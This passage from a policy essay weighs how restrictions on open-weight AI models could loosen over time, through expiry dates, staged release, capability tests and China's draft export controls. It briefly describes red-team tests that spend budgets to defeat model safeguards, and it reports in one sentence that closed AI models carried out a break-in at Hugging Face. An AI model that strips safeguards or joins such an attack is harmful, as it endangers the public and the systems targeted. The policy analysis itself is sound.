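NTIA wrote its advice under a Biden executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Parts of the monitoring survive, such as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but a link between test results and government action is much harder to find. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the August framework. Developers therefore cannot tell what test result, if any, would end the exemption for American open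 models. The threatened sanctions on Chinese companies concern copying, and the proposed disclosure rule concerns where a model comes from, so neither depends on how dangerous the model is.

### Building revision into a rule

An expiry date ends a restriction unless the legislature renews it. This puts the burden on supporters to show that the restriction is still needed, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at the evidence. Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and didn't renew the ban when it expired in 2004. A divided legislature might let a useful limit on model weights lapse the same way, or renew a pointless one with little debate. The term also has to suit the subject, since five years is short for most laws but would cover many generations of AI models.

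A scheduled review requires someone to examine a restriction but does not itself end it. California's SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt most of them. A review is more useful if the agency must publish its reasons and the restriction loosens automatically when the agency misses the deadline.

A legislature can also let an agency change the threshold, as the EU did when it let the European Commission change the amount of training compute at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Delegation is the fastest of these formal methods, and the agency can use it to tighten a rule as easily as to loosen it. Developers would have some protection if the agency had to give notice, publish its evidence and hear objections, as NIH did after 1979.

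These devices do little for an open developer unless the law includes a test that an open model can pass. "The model must be safe" is too vague to prove. A usable test would specify the dangerous tasks, how much time, money and data testers may use to remove safeguards, which existing models they compare the results with, and the highest score that passes. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss had some of these features. A developer that fails would need the right to try again with a better safeguard. The agency should also have to justify any later change in the testers' budget, because raising it without limit would turn the test back into a ban.

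### Staged release and tiered access

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and looks for problems before each one. Moonshot and Mistral briefly offered hosted access to Kimi K3 and Large 4, respectively, before publishing the weights. NTIA listed mandatory staged release among the government's options.

During a hosted stage, the developer can learn how people try to misuse a model and which jailbreaks work. It can't learn what people will do once they can retrain the model, unless it also gives some testers the weights. A staged release also needs a rule for which findings would stop the next stage, because otherwise the hosted period only delays the irreversible decision to release the weights.

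Tiered access gives different people different degrees of access, possibly permanently. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to treating models as either open or closed. They cite a six-level scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from fully closed to fully open. Downloadable weights are the fifth level, and hosted services and staged access are less open.

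Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels based a policy proposal on this idea. Public AI safety institutes would help define risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would prepare a plan for staged release. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but was valuable for science, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights.

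Verified downloads depend on every recipient keeping the files secure. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 laboratories each have a 1 in 500 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. With 20 laboratories it is about 4%, but far fewer researchers benefit. A sandbox is safer, though it may not suit a hospital that needs the model on its own machines.

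The proposal accepts that some models may become too capable for any tier of openness to be safe, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It also allows the tiers to change if better ways of tracing or protecting models appear, which makes it more flexible than a permanent ban. But a tier that lets a developer share a model only with approved researchers is still a ban on open release for that model, even if the ban is justified.

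### One model under three limits

The choice of threshold can decide whether a restriction loosens over time. As a hypothetical example, a laboratory finishes training a model in January, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The three possible laws below, with invented test scores, illustrate the effect of the threshold.

The compute limit forbids the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The capability limit forbids release if the model solves more than 50 of 100 problems in dangerous biology after testers have spent $10,000 trying to defeat its safeguards. The published-model limit uses the same test but allows release if the model scores no higher than the best model already published anywhere.

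| Month | Compute limit | Capability limit | Published-model limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Blocked, at 1.5 times the limit | Blocked, with a score of 60 | Blocked, because the best published model scores 52 |
| May | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed, because a foreign laboratory has published a model that scores 63 |
| September | Blocked, and a smaller rival's new model is now over the limit too | A new version scores 40 and is allowed | Allowed |
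| December | Blocked | Allowed, although a better attack now raises the new version's score to 55 | Allowed, and the limit has risen to 75 |

Under the compute limit, the laboratory can do nothing to make the original model legal. The limit also comes to cover other developers as they use more compute. The smaller rival trained its January model with 4 × 10^25 operations. If it quadruples its compute over the year, it will pass the 10^26 limit around the end of August, even though it may be no closer to the frontier than before. Another developer with more efficient methods could stay below the limit and legally publish a more dangerous model.

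The capability limit allows release in September because the laboratory has trained a new version on text with the dangerous biology filtered out. Repeating the training is expensive, but it gives the laboratory a way to meet the limit. By December, researchers have found a better way to restore the missing knowledge for the same $10,000. The new version would now fail the test, but the laboratory has already published it. Officials could reduce this risk by adding a safety margin to the passing score, or by giving testers more resources than they expect attackers to have.

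Under the published-model limit, the laboratory can publish its original weights in May, with no improvement in safety, because someone abroad has published worse ones. In December, another foreign release raises the limit to 75. The limit everywhere else therefore depends on the most permissive country with a capable laboratory. That is reasonable if all that matters is what one more release adds. But a developer bound by this rule can only match the best open model. If every country adopted and enforced the rule, no lawful release could raise the limit again.

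The EU's Code of Practice and the January 2025 American export rule both used published models as a baseline for relaxing duties on other models. Neither used that baseline to decide which weights developers could publish.

### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China proposed a rule that combines fixed and relative limits. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's technical thresholds include training with 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. Accounts differ on how these thresholds combine with another criterion, training on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the parameter threshold applies only to models trained on such data.

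The fixed thresholds would cover more models each year. Kimi K3 already has more than two trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion. The top-ten criterion, by contrast, could cover a model in January and no longer cover it by December because ten better models had appeared, even though it was just as dangerous. The criterion is nearly the reverse of the published-model limit, because it restricts the leading models even if they are all harmless.

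How much the draft would restrict open release depends on the licensing procedure. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and the commerce ministry has promised quick or automatic licences for open-source exports. Alex Colville, an analyst cited by Shivam, found it unclear what that promise would mean in practice. If filing automatically produces a licence, the rule resembles the American notification requirement for encryption code in 2000. But officials could stop a release without changing the rule if they can hold up an application.

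Part of the scheme took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list, and thinks the government is collecting data to decide what to license. Licensing technology abroad and transferring its ownership both trigger registration, and the ministry can add other triggers. It is unclear whether posting free weights publicly counts. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration began, so the interim rule evidently did not stop the most prominent Chinese release of the autumn.

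Registration is a sensible way to learn before restricting, and it is stricter than NTIA's plan because companies have to take part. It will end when the revised export list takes effect, but no date has been fixed for that. If the ministry never finished the list, registration could continue indefinitely.

### A ban after an incident

Governments may not wait for any of these procedures. Scott Alexander predicts a ban after the first serious AI-assisted attack. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that the public resists even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then supports drastic measures after it happens, as with 9/11 and COVID. In his example, an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would lead the government to panic and ban everything. He therefore advises people who fear open models to state their prediction honestly and save their political influence for dangers that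 would give no warning.

His prediction is plausible, but the response would depend on whether open models were blamed. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was serious, yet two weeks later the administration exempted American open models from its review. OpenAI's closed models had carried out that attack, and Hugging Face had used an open model to help investigate it. An attack that investigators traced to downloaded weights would probably have a very different effect.

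A ban written within days of an attack would tend to use the limit that was easiest to write, such as training compute or country of origin, and legislators might not include an expiry date. It also could not recall the model the attacker had used. Governments could prepare a better rule in advance, such as a 90-day hold on new open-weight releases above a stated capability. The hold would end unless an agency published evidence that an open model had made the attack possible or much worse, and specified what a developer would have to show to resume publishing.

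That evidence might be hard to find. Developers have no records of how their models are used on private computers, and an attacker may have used a model only for information that was easy to find elsewhere. If investigators could not tell whether open models had played a part, the hold would end under this design, but it would continue if developers had to prove that they had not.
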